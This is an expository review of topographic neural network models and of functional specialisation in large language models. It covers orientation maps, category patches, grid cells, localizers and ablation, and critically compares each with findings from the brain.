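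Pinwheels sound like a more specific success than smoothness, but they nearly follow from it. One can describe an orientation map by two smooth quantities, the preference for horizontal over vertical edges and the preference for one diagonal over the other. Each quantity is zero along certain lines on the sheet. Where a line of the first kind crosses one of the second, no angle is preferred and all the angles meet, which makes a pinwheel. If both quantities are random waves with wavelength $\Lambda$, the average density of crossings is

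$$\frac{1}{4\pi}\left(\frac{2\pi}{\Lambda}\right)^2=\frac{\pi}{\Lambda^2}$$

or 3.14 per squared column spacing, about the macaque value. A random map with evenly spaced columns thus matches the macaque's density better than the TDANN does. The spacing itself is also off, at about 3.5 millimetres in the TDANN and 1 millimetre in macaques. Margalit and colleagues put this down partly to their having modelled the larger human cortex, and report that more units would reduce it.

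The TDANN's orientation map also depends partly on how the units were arranged before the final training. Units in a convolutional network share weights with units all over the sheet, so training can't make an arbitrary arrangement smooth. Margalit and colleagues therefore trained a first network without the spatial loss and swapped its units around until neighbours responded similarly to striped patterns. They then froze the positions, reset the weights and trained the network again with the spatial loss. They had already placed the units according to their position in the visual field, so the TDANN's retinotopy is built in.

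The value $\alpha=0.25$ was chosen because it gave the best match with brain data on most of the benchmarks. Each match is therefore weaker as a prediction, but a single number can't be tuned to fit every benchmark separately, and values between 0.1 and 0.25 worked for both V1 and the higher visual areas.

### Which categories form patches

In a later layer, the TDANN formed patches for faces, bodies, written characters and places, and their number and size did not differ significantly from those in eight people. Units selective for faces and for bodies overlapped about as much as in people. Units selective for faces and for places overlapped less than in people, with a score of 0.14 to 0.26 compared with 0.40 to 0.45 (0.5 means no relationship). The model also had patches for objects, which the human data lacked.

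The spatial loss has no term for faces, so these results are stronger evidence of brain-like organisation than the pinwheels are. The results also depended on the training task. With the same spatial loss and the same $\alpha$, a network trained to name objects formed no patches, and networks trained on noise or simple patterns developed only the V1-like maps. Margalit and colleagues conclude that self-supervised learning is critical. But they had chosen $\alpha$ for the self-supervised network, and another design produces patches without self-supervision.

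That design is the All-TNN (all-topographic neural network), which Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, trained to name objects from 565 categories. Its units don't share weights, so each location can learn its own features. The spatial loss applies to the weights instead of the responses, because neighbours could respond together to two different features that often occur in the same pictures:

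$$\mathcal L_S=\sum_{\text{layers}}\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\frac{\delta(w_{i,j},w_{i+1,j})+\delta(w_{i,j},w_{i,j+1})}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity, $w_{i,j}$ holds the weights of the unit in row $i$ and column $j$, and $N$ is the number of units in the layer. The last layer formed clusters for faces, places and tools. Without the spatial loss, the same network had a salt-and-pepper arrangement, so the regularities in natural photographs don't produce a smooth map by themselves.

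The All-TNN's first layer had its most varied features in the middle of the sheet and more uniform ones towards the edges. Nothing in the loss favours the middle, since the sheet wraps around at its borders. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training pictures towards the bottom right, the varied region moved with them. Lu and colleagues liken this region to cortical magnification, the extra cortex that primates devote to the centre of gaze. *Convolutional neural networks develop major organizational principles of early visual cortex* supports a competing explanation, because magnification arose in ordinary convolutional networks once their input sampled the picture as densely at each point as the retina does.

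Lu and colleagues also tested whether the layout affects behaviour. Thirty people saw each object for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen and chose its category. For each category, they mapped people's accuracy by position and compared these maps with the models'. The average correlation was 0.31 for an All-TNN with a moderate spatial loss, 0.24 for the same network without the loss, and 0.10 for a convolutional network. Two thirds of the gain over the convolutional network therefore came from dropping shared weights, and one third from the layout. The layout did not improve object recognition. The All-TNN named 36.0 percent of test pictures correctly with the spatial loss and 36.9 percent without it, while the convolutional network named 43.2 percent correctly.

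The interactive topographic network (ITN), which Nicholas Blauch and colleagues published in 2022, constrains wiring more directly. It penalises long connections within and between its simulated areas and restricts which connections may excite or inhibit. As a result, clusters form for different categories. When Margalit and colleagues trained a version of it on their own pictures, its patches were realistic in size, but it had more than twice as many as people do.

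Local rules like these also can't determine where on the sheet a patch forms. In monkeys, the location seems to depend on an earlier map.

In an independent test of the TDANN, *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues, 2025) scanned 18 people while they looked at body parts and objects. On the side of the left occipitotemporal cortex, the areas for hands and tools overlapped, and responses to objects changed gradually with how much the objects have to do with action. The TDANN separated animate from inanimate things, as the underside of the human temporal lobe does, but showed no trace of the action gradient. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the TDANN is a model of the underside. But shape and animacy also dominated the representations of the networks in the study, apart from any layout, so a better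 spatial loss probably wouldn't help. A network trained only on still pictures, with no experience of handling objects, may lack the features that are laid out along the gradient in the brain.

### Nouns and verbs

Rathi and colleagues trained their language model, TopoLM, with the TDANN's spatial loss, halved so that it ranges from 0 to 1 and computed in small neighbourhoods of the grid. They gave each layer a different random arrangement of units, because otherwise the model could achieve a low spatial loss simply by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer.

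The layout was tested with nouns and verbs, which activate different patches of human cortex. Each unit was scored on how strongly it preferred one to the other, and the clustering of these scores was measured with Moran's $I$, which is roughly the correlation between a unit's score and those of its eight neighbours. Both steps were repeated after blurring the model's activity to imitate fMRI.

| Map of noun and verb preference | Single units | After simulated fMRI blur |
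|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same model without the spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Human cortex (real fMRI, group result) | – | 0.96 |

The model without a layout jumps from 0.11 to 0.60, and the blur alone accounts for this. The simulated blur has a width of two grid steps at half its height. Applied to independent noise, it gives two units at distance $d$ a correlation of $2^{-d^2/2}$. Four of a unit's neighbours are at distance 1 and four at distance $\sqrt2$, so the average is

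$$\tfrac12\left(2^{-1/2}+2^{-1}\right)\approx0.60$$

The baseline for the blurred score of 0.81 is therefore 0.60, not zero. The human score of 0.96 also includes the scanner's blur, and averaging over people smooths the map further, so the score doesn't measure how strongly the neurons cluster.

The *Topoformer* row shows why a clustering score can't establish a resemblance to the brain. *Topoformer* gets its layout from local connections instead of a loss. Its map was smoother than TopoLM's, but only about a tenth of its units had a statistically significant preference for nouns or verbs. When neighbouring units respond alike, the map will be fairly smooth for almost any contrast. Mapping the contrast between two arbitrary groups of the same words would show how much smoothness to expect from any contrast.

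A comparison within TopoLM avoids this problem. An earlier brain study found separate responses to nouns and verbs for concrete words but not for abstract ones. TopoLM's clustering score was 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, while the model without a layout scored 0.11 and 0.12. The spatial loss doesn't distinguish the two kinds of word, so the difference must come from what the model learned about them. The reason may only be that concrete nouns and verbs differ more in the contexts where they occur than abstract ones do, but that could be the reason in people too. The evidence is still limited because Rathi and colleagues did not have the brain study's recordings and could compare only the overall pattern.

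Other results were less brain-like. The human language network responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, but TopoLM's language clusters did not. The model without a spatial layout did not either, so the layout does not explain this mismatch with the brain.

### A layout added to a finished model

Designers can also add a layout after training. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that handles pictures, sound and text. After each layer, they added a matrix that can mix the layer's units before placing them on one large sheet. They trained the resulting model, Topo-Omni, on about 4,500 videos with a spatial loss, and also trained it to reproduce the original model's outputs.

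Clusters formed for faces, scenes, speech and several other categories. The designers had placed the vision and sound layers side by side and the language layers above them, so the separate regions for the senses were built in. The face cluster's responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area, but the same model trained without the spatial loss matched human response profiles about as well. Adding the spatial loss also barely changed how well the model predicted fMRI responses, with differences of at most 0.005 in all twelve visual regions tested.

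AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the model to look for new selective regions in the brain. They derived one contrast for animals and one for natural landscapes, and both identified patches in the prefrontal cortex of people watching films. The model predicted which categories would have selective regions but not where those regions would be, since its sheet has no counterpart to the prefrontal cortex. A version without a spatial layout could have supplied the same contrasts. Both findings rest on a single set of recordings.

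Margalit and colleagues had reported a similar result for regression, but in a stricter test that paired single units with single voxels, the TDANN did clearly better than networks without the spatial loss. It also had about 13 effective dimensions, against 17 for the human data and 28 for the same network without the loss. They conclude that the layout makes the features themselves more brain-like. But pooling neurons into voxels also makes responses more alike and lowers their dimensionality, so the spatial loss may partly be reproducing an effect of the scanner. Recordings from single neurons would help separate the two explanations.

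A layout might also make models easier to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained vision transformers with a penalty on differences between neighbours' weights. For each category, they took the 16 most active units, recorded their activity on a picture of that category, and copied it in while the model processed another picture. This changed the output 2.79 times as much as copying 16 random units did, compared with 1.68 times in a model without the penalty. The penalty did not make single units or autoencoder features more selective.

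It is doubtful that the layout caused the increase. The 16 units were only 6 percent closer together than in the ordinary model, where they were spread out almost at random. A weaker penalty raised the ratio to 2.27 without bringing the units significantly closer together. The penalty seems to have concentrated the effect in fewer units without placing those units much closer together.

### Grid cells

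The same problem of separating built-in from learned structure caused a dispute over grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that help to track an animal's position. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, which together form a hexagonal lattice. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position from its speed and direction, a task called path integration. Some of its units developed hexagonal firing patterns. Other groups reported similar results, and many readers took them as evidence that grid cells are the natural solution to navigation.

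Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also found grid-like units in networks that navigate by vision, but "under a proper setting of training parameters". They found such units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks as well, and concluded that the grid is an effective code for both brains and machines. Because grid-like units also appear in networks that don't navigate, their presence is weaker evidence that they exist for navigation.

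In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained large numbers of networks with different settings and found that most learned path integration but few developed grid cells. The result depended largely on the training target. These networks are usually trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which fires around one location, rather than to output coordinates. The designers decide what that activity looks like. Grid cells appeared reliably when each place cell had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, but only for some widths of the centre.

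The mathematics shows how such a target can contain the answer. Suppose that a place cell's activity is a narrow bell curve of width $s$ minus a wider one of width $\sqrt2\,s$. Broken down into waves, its strength at wavenumber $k$ is

$$e^{-s^2k^2/2}-e^{-s^2k^2}$$

which is zero for very slow waves and greatest at $k^*=\sqrt{2\ln2}/s$. A network with limited capacity does best to represent the strongest waves, for much the same reason that principal components of smooth data are waves. If its units can't have negative activity, the best combination is three such waves at 60-degree angles, and their sum is a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of

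$$\frac{4\pi}{\sqrt3\,k^*}\approx6.2\,s$$

A width $s$ of 12 centimetres gives a grid spacing of 74 centimetres, so the designers set the spacing when they chose $s$. If the target is a single bell curve, the longest waves are the strongest and no particular spacing stands out.

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had developed this theory before the critique, replied that it correctly predicts which targets robustly produce grids and which produce none, so the failed networks confirm it. This is a good answer to the charge that the results are a fluke, but it doesn't address the objection that the target was chosen to produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues also doubt that real place cells have such a surround.

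According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of these theories, an efficient code for position is enough to produce hexagonal units, but their lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns them, as they are within a group of neighbouring grid cells in the brain. The alignment is better evidence for the navigation account than the hexagons are, because the place-cell target favours no direction. One mismatch is that no trained network has been reported to update position the way older, hand-built models do, through cells that respond to both location and heading. Another is that animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, whereas many of these networks form only one.

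## Specialised groups of units and the effect of removing them

Much of what neurologists know about brain regions comes from people who lost an ability after one region was damaged. Ablation, which removes or replaces the activity of chosen units, is a similar test for a language model. It doesn't require the units to have a spatial location, so it works on standard models.

Losing one ability after brain damage isn't enough to show that the damaged region specialises in it. If a patient with damage to region A can no longer form sentences but still adds correctly, grammar may be more fragile than addition. A second patient, with damage to region B, who can form sentences but can no longer add, rules out that explanation. Neuroscientists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

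### Four networks in the human brain

Han and colleagues compare their models with four networks in the human cortex. The language network responds to sentences but barely to arithmetic or music. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues note in *The LLM Language Network* (2025) that people with damage confined to this network lose much of their language but largely keep arithmetic, general reasoning and the ability to work out what others think. The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, becomes more active as almost any kind of task, including mathematics and logic, gets harder. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what someone believes or wants, and the intuitive-physics network responds when they predict how objects will behave.

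Researchers define these networks by what they respond to, so they find them in each person with a localizer, a short experiment that compares two conditions differing mainly in the process of interest.

| Network | Main condition | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences | Lists of nonwords |
| Multiple-demand | Hard problems | Easy problems |
| Theory of mind | Stories about a false belief | Stories about an outdated photograph or map |
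| Intuitive physics | Which way will this tower of blocks fall? | Does it have more blue or yellow blocks? |

The contrast selects voxels that respond much more to sentences than to nonwords. It excludes voxels that process the shapes of letters, because they respond similarly to both.

The division in the table is not settled. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) cites neuroscientists who think the case for a separate language network relies too much on fMRI, and others who doubt that one can separate the form of language from its use. Jason Fischer and colleagues, who described the intuitive-physics regions in 2016, also reported that these regions overlap with the multiple-demand network.

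### Localizers in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues gave language models the same kind of test. They presented 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, and recorded each unit's activation at the output of every transformer block. For each unit they computed

$$t=\frac{\bar a_{\text{sentences}}-\bar a_{\text{nonwords}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sentences}}/240+s^2_{\text{nonwords}}/240}}$$

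where $\bar a$ is the average activation and $s^2$ its variance. The units with the highest $t$ became the model's "language network". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 1 percent is about 1,300 units.

Without these units, models that had correctly continued "The quick brown fox" wrote gibberish. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made little difference. In ten models, removing just 0.125 percent of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. Like the human network, the selected units responded most strongly to sentences, less strongly to unconnected words and to sentences with made-up content words, and least to nonwords.

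The other localizers gave mixed results. Ablating the multiple-demand units had the expected effect in three of ten models, and ablating the theory-of-mind units did in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the 1 percent of units that a localizer selected did no more harm than removing random units or the least active ones. Removing the mathematics units harmed theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. The localizers may be at fault, since the mathematics one contrasted only easy and hard addition and subtraction, and the theory-of-mind one had ten stories per condition. The choice of localizer matters. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), the estimated effect for one prediction was 0.59 with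 one localizer and 0.19 with another.

Hanna and colleagues also doubt the language result. Some units in a layer have activations up to 20 times larger than the rest, and they argue that a method based on differences in activation will tend to select these outliers, whose removal badly damages a model whatever their function. The first part of this objection is weak, because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 leaves $t$ unchanged. The second part still matters, because setting a unit to zero can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Comparing the language units with random units that have similarly large activations would show how much of the damage comes from this effect.

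The experiment also can't produce a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't do any task, because it receives every task as text.

### Forty-six tasks and their most important neurons

Han and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the tasks. They chose 46 tasks, with 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), eight in language, and nine each in physical and social reasoning. Every task consists of minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", or "the key is" and "the keys are". The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

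To find the neurons behind each task, they used attribution patching. Ideally, one would replace each neuron's activation with its value on the other problem in the pair and see how much the answer changes. With one to two and a half million neurons per model, that would take far too many runs, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$\text{score}_i=(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

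Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $L$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.5. Its score is $2\times0.5=1$. A neuron scores 0 if its activation is the same for both words or if it has no effect on the verb. The method assumes that each effect is linear, so its scores can be inaccurate for neurons whose effects are not.

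Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of ten that share two neurons contain 18 different neurons, so their index is 2/18, or 11 percent. The index averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains.

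They also let an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, and compared the groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index. This index counts the pairs of tasks that both groupings put together. Suppose that the true groups are ABC and DEF and the algorithm returns AB and CDEF. Four pairs (AB, DE, DF and EF) are together in both. The true groups contain six pairs and the algorithm's groups seven, out of 15 possible pairs, so chance alone would give $6\times7/15=2.8$ matches. The index is

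$$\frac{4-2.8}{(6+7)/2-2.8}=0.32$$

where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 is chance. Han and colleagues obtained 0.78. With domains of these sizes, moving four formal tasks into the language group would give about the same value (0.76). The algorithm had to return four groups, so the result doesn't show that four is the natural number.

The ablation test changed the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model performed another. For instance, while the model worked on "86 + 15", these neurons received the values they would have had for "86 + 16". If the neurons carry the relevant information, the model should become more likely to answer 102 instead of 101. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

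| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The headline figures mostly reflect formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19 points. The effect for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so the causal evidence is good for three of the four domains.

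All four sets of neurons lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons are also common in early ones. Since neurons have no position within a layer, the sets resemble the brain's networks in function but not in spatial layout.

### What the controls rule out

The pattern holds at different cutoffs but weakens as more neurons are included. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05 percent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 percent. Han and colleagues explain that weaker neurons are less specialised and that large sets overlap more by chance. Chance explains little of the drop, because random sets of 5 percent would overlap by only 2.6 percent, and subtracting this from both averages raises the ratio only to 1.5. The specialisation therefore seems to be concentrated in a small core of neurons, with many others contributing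 to several domains. Even in the core, different domains share far more neurons than two random sets of 0.1 percent, which would overlap by only 0.05 percent.

The method of ablation also affects the size of the losses. Replacing the neurons' values with those from the alternative problem removes information and also supplies the wrong answer. In one model, setting the neurons to zero instead reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 6.2, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 3.7. The losses in other domains stayed below one point. The effect was still selective, but the model could do most of these problems without its "most important" neurons. In an example closer to brain damage, Han and colleagues set 5 percent of the neurons to zero and asked about a rubber band left in a hot car. The result was a clear double dissociation, though on a single question. The model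 gave correct physics in broken grammar without the language neurons, and wrong physics in good grammar without the physics neurons.

A more serious worry is that tasks in a domain share vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by neurons, the best of four text measures reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value for neurons. Sharing a domain still predicted overlap between two tasks after they controlled for prompt similarity. But this effect was only 0.14 when they measured similarity with SBERT, a network that represents the meaning of whole sentences, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the simpler measures. Vocabulary and meaning therefore explain some of the grouping but probably not all of it.

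Their other control was GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but fails the rest. It separated language from reasoning but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the finer division depends on being able to solve the problems. But GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for a large model that handles the vocabulary but doesn't reason. It mostly ranked the same answer higher for both problems in a pair, and attribution patching works on the difference between them, so its scores may be largely noise. It also has only about 37,000 of these neurons, which leaves 37 per task. A better test would vary content and task independently, for example by asking a large model grammar questions about sinking stones and physics questions that use the same words.

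None of the controls deals directly with format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use a template with two worked examples, three of the social tasks use a similar one, and many of the formal tasks have numerical answers. Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last token before the answer, where neurons that help produce a certain kind of answer are likely to score high regardless of the preceding reasoning. They could use their existing data to test whether the templated physical tasks share more neurons with the templated social tasks or with the two physical tasks that lack the template. Some results count against a pure format effect. Arithmetic in words shares neurons with arithmetic in symbols, and code is grouped with mathematics rather than with language, as it is in the brain.

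Han and colleagues relied on earlier studies for their brain evidence, and they acknowledge that researchers have never tested many of the 46 tasks against brain responses. Their domains are "well-motivated hypotheses" about which network each task would engage. The intuitive-physics tasks are doubtful because people in the original experiment watched towers of blocks, while the models read sentences about rubber ducks. If some of these written problems engage the multiple-demand network in people, the model's separation of physical from formal reasoning would be a difference from the brain. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) uses brain data to test whether specialising a model in one domain improves its match with the corresponding brain system, but it does not test whether ordinary models divide their work as brains do.

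The choice of domains also limits what the analysis could find. Yu and colleagues, who grouped neurons without choosing domains in advance, named their modules programming, mathematics, writing and translation, among others. With more modules, programming split into debugging and system programming. These are topics in a collection of instructions for chatbots, just as Han and colleagues' domains are topics in cognitive neuroscience. Both divisions could be real, since a model may have structure at several levels, but then the grouping that matches neuroscience is one of several that the same neurons would support.

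The evidence, including interventions on the models, supports a division of labour in large language models that resembles the one neuroscientists have described in people.

### Less tidy results

Hanna and colleagues tested a coarser division between formal competence, which means getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which means using it to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) proposed this division in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits for five tasks of each kind in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do a task by itself, even when the rest of the model receives misleading input.

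If models had a unified language network, circuits for formal tasks should overlap strongly with each other. Their median overlap was 0.15, barely higher than the 0.11 between formal and functional tasks. Differences in circuit size also limit how much they can overlap. A circuit with 0.71 percent of the connections and one with 3 percent can reach at most 0.24, even if the larger contains the smaller.

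Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how well one task's circuit performs another task:

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\varnothing}{m-m_\varnothing}$$

Here $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ is the circuit's score and $m_\varnothing$ is the score when the whole model gets the misleading input. If these are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the circuit recovers a quarter of the performance. The median fraction recovered was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between formal and functional tasks. By this measure, formal tasks form a loose group.

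Part of the contrast with Han and colleagues may come from the choice of language tasks. Five of their eight test agreement, such as "this hat" against "these hats", compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding in its title. Neurons shared across agreement tasks would raise the overlap between Han and colleagues' language tasks without being a general language network. Han and colleagues also used much larger models, and specialisation may grow with size.

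*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for divisions within language, starting from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Speech is typically halting and ungrammatical in Broca's aphasia, and fluent but hard to understand in Wernicke's. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients, then searched 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resemble one type or the other. Across 13 pairs of Broca-like and Wernicke-like sets, a median of 54 percent of the heads in the smaller set were also in the other, three times the overlap expected by chance. The study concludes that the functions are densely entangled.

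This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who treat grammar and word meaning as one domain. The human language network also responds to both without separating them. The lesions are weak evidence about either function because the search optimised the output for a single prompt. On other prompts, the models produced the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers. Such a lesion seems to damage language in general, and to produce a particular type of aphasia only because it was fitted to one answer.

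Shared units also don't prove that functions are entangled. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out that two functions can use the same neurons and still occupy separate directions in activation space. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and scored how cleanly removing part of a network disrupted one task while sparing another. Removing single neurons gave a clear double dissociation in networks with the softplus activation function, which scored 0.59, but networks with the tanh function scored 0. The tanh networks scored 0.37 when they rotated the activation space and removed directions instead of neurons.

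### From two cases to a general principle

Han and colleagues argue that if brains and language models both separate language from several kinds of reasoning, modularity may be a general principle of intelligent systems. Similarly, bats and birds evolved wings independently, which suggests that wings are a good solution to flight. One explanation for modularity in brains is that keeping most neurons silent saves energy, but language models have no such energy constraint. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other, both while a system is running and while it is learning.

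The point about energy is the more secure of the two, because one counterexample is enough to establish it. If models specialise without an energy cost, specialisation doesn't require one, even if such a cost helped to produce it in the brain.

A general principle needs support from several independent cases, and language models are not independent of brains. They learn from text that people wrote, in which many of these subjects are already separate. Arithmetic and people's feelings, for example, rarely appear on the same page. The six models also share an architecture and much of their training data, so their agreement with one another adds little. Image networks provide better support because they don't learn from human writing. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed largely separate parts for each, although those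 networks still learned from labels that people had chosen.

Saha and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the idea that task demands produce separate neurons. Their two kinds of network learned the same tasks, but whether single neurons specialised depended on the activation function. Separate directions appeared in both kinds. If a principle does hold across intelligent systems, it may be that different computations stay separable, while whether they use separate or mixed neurons depends on the hardware. Interference could still explain why the computations stay separable. Researchers could test this by tracking the groups through training and checking whether models that separate their tasks earlier also learn new tasks with less loss of performance on old ones.
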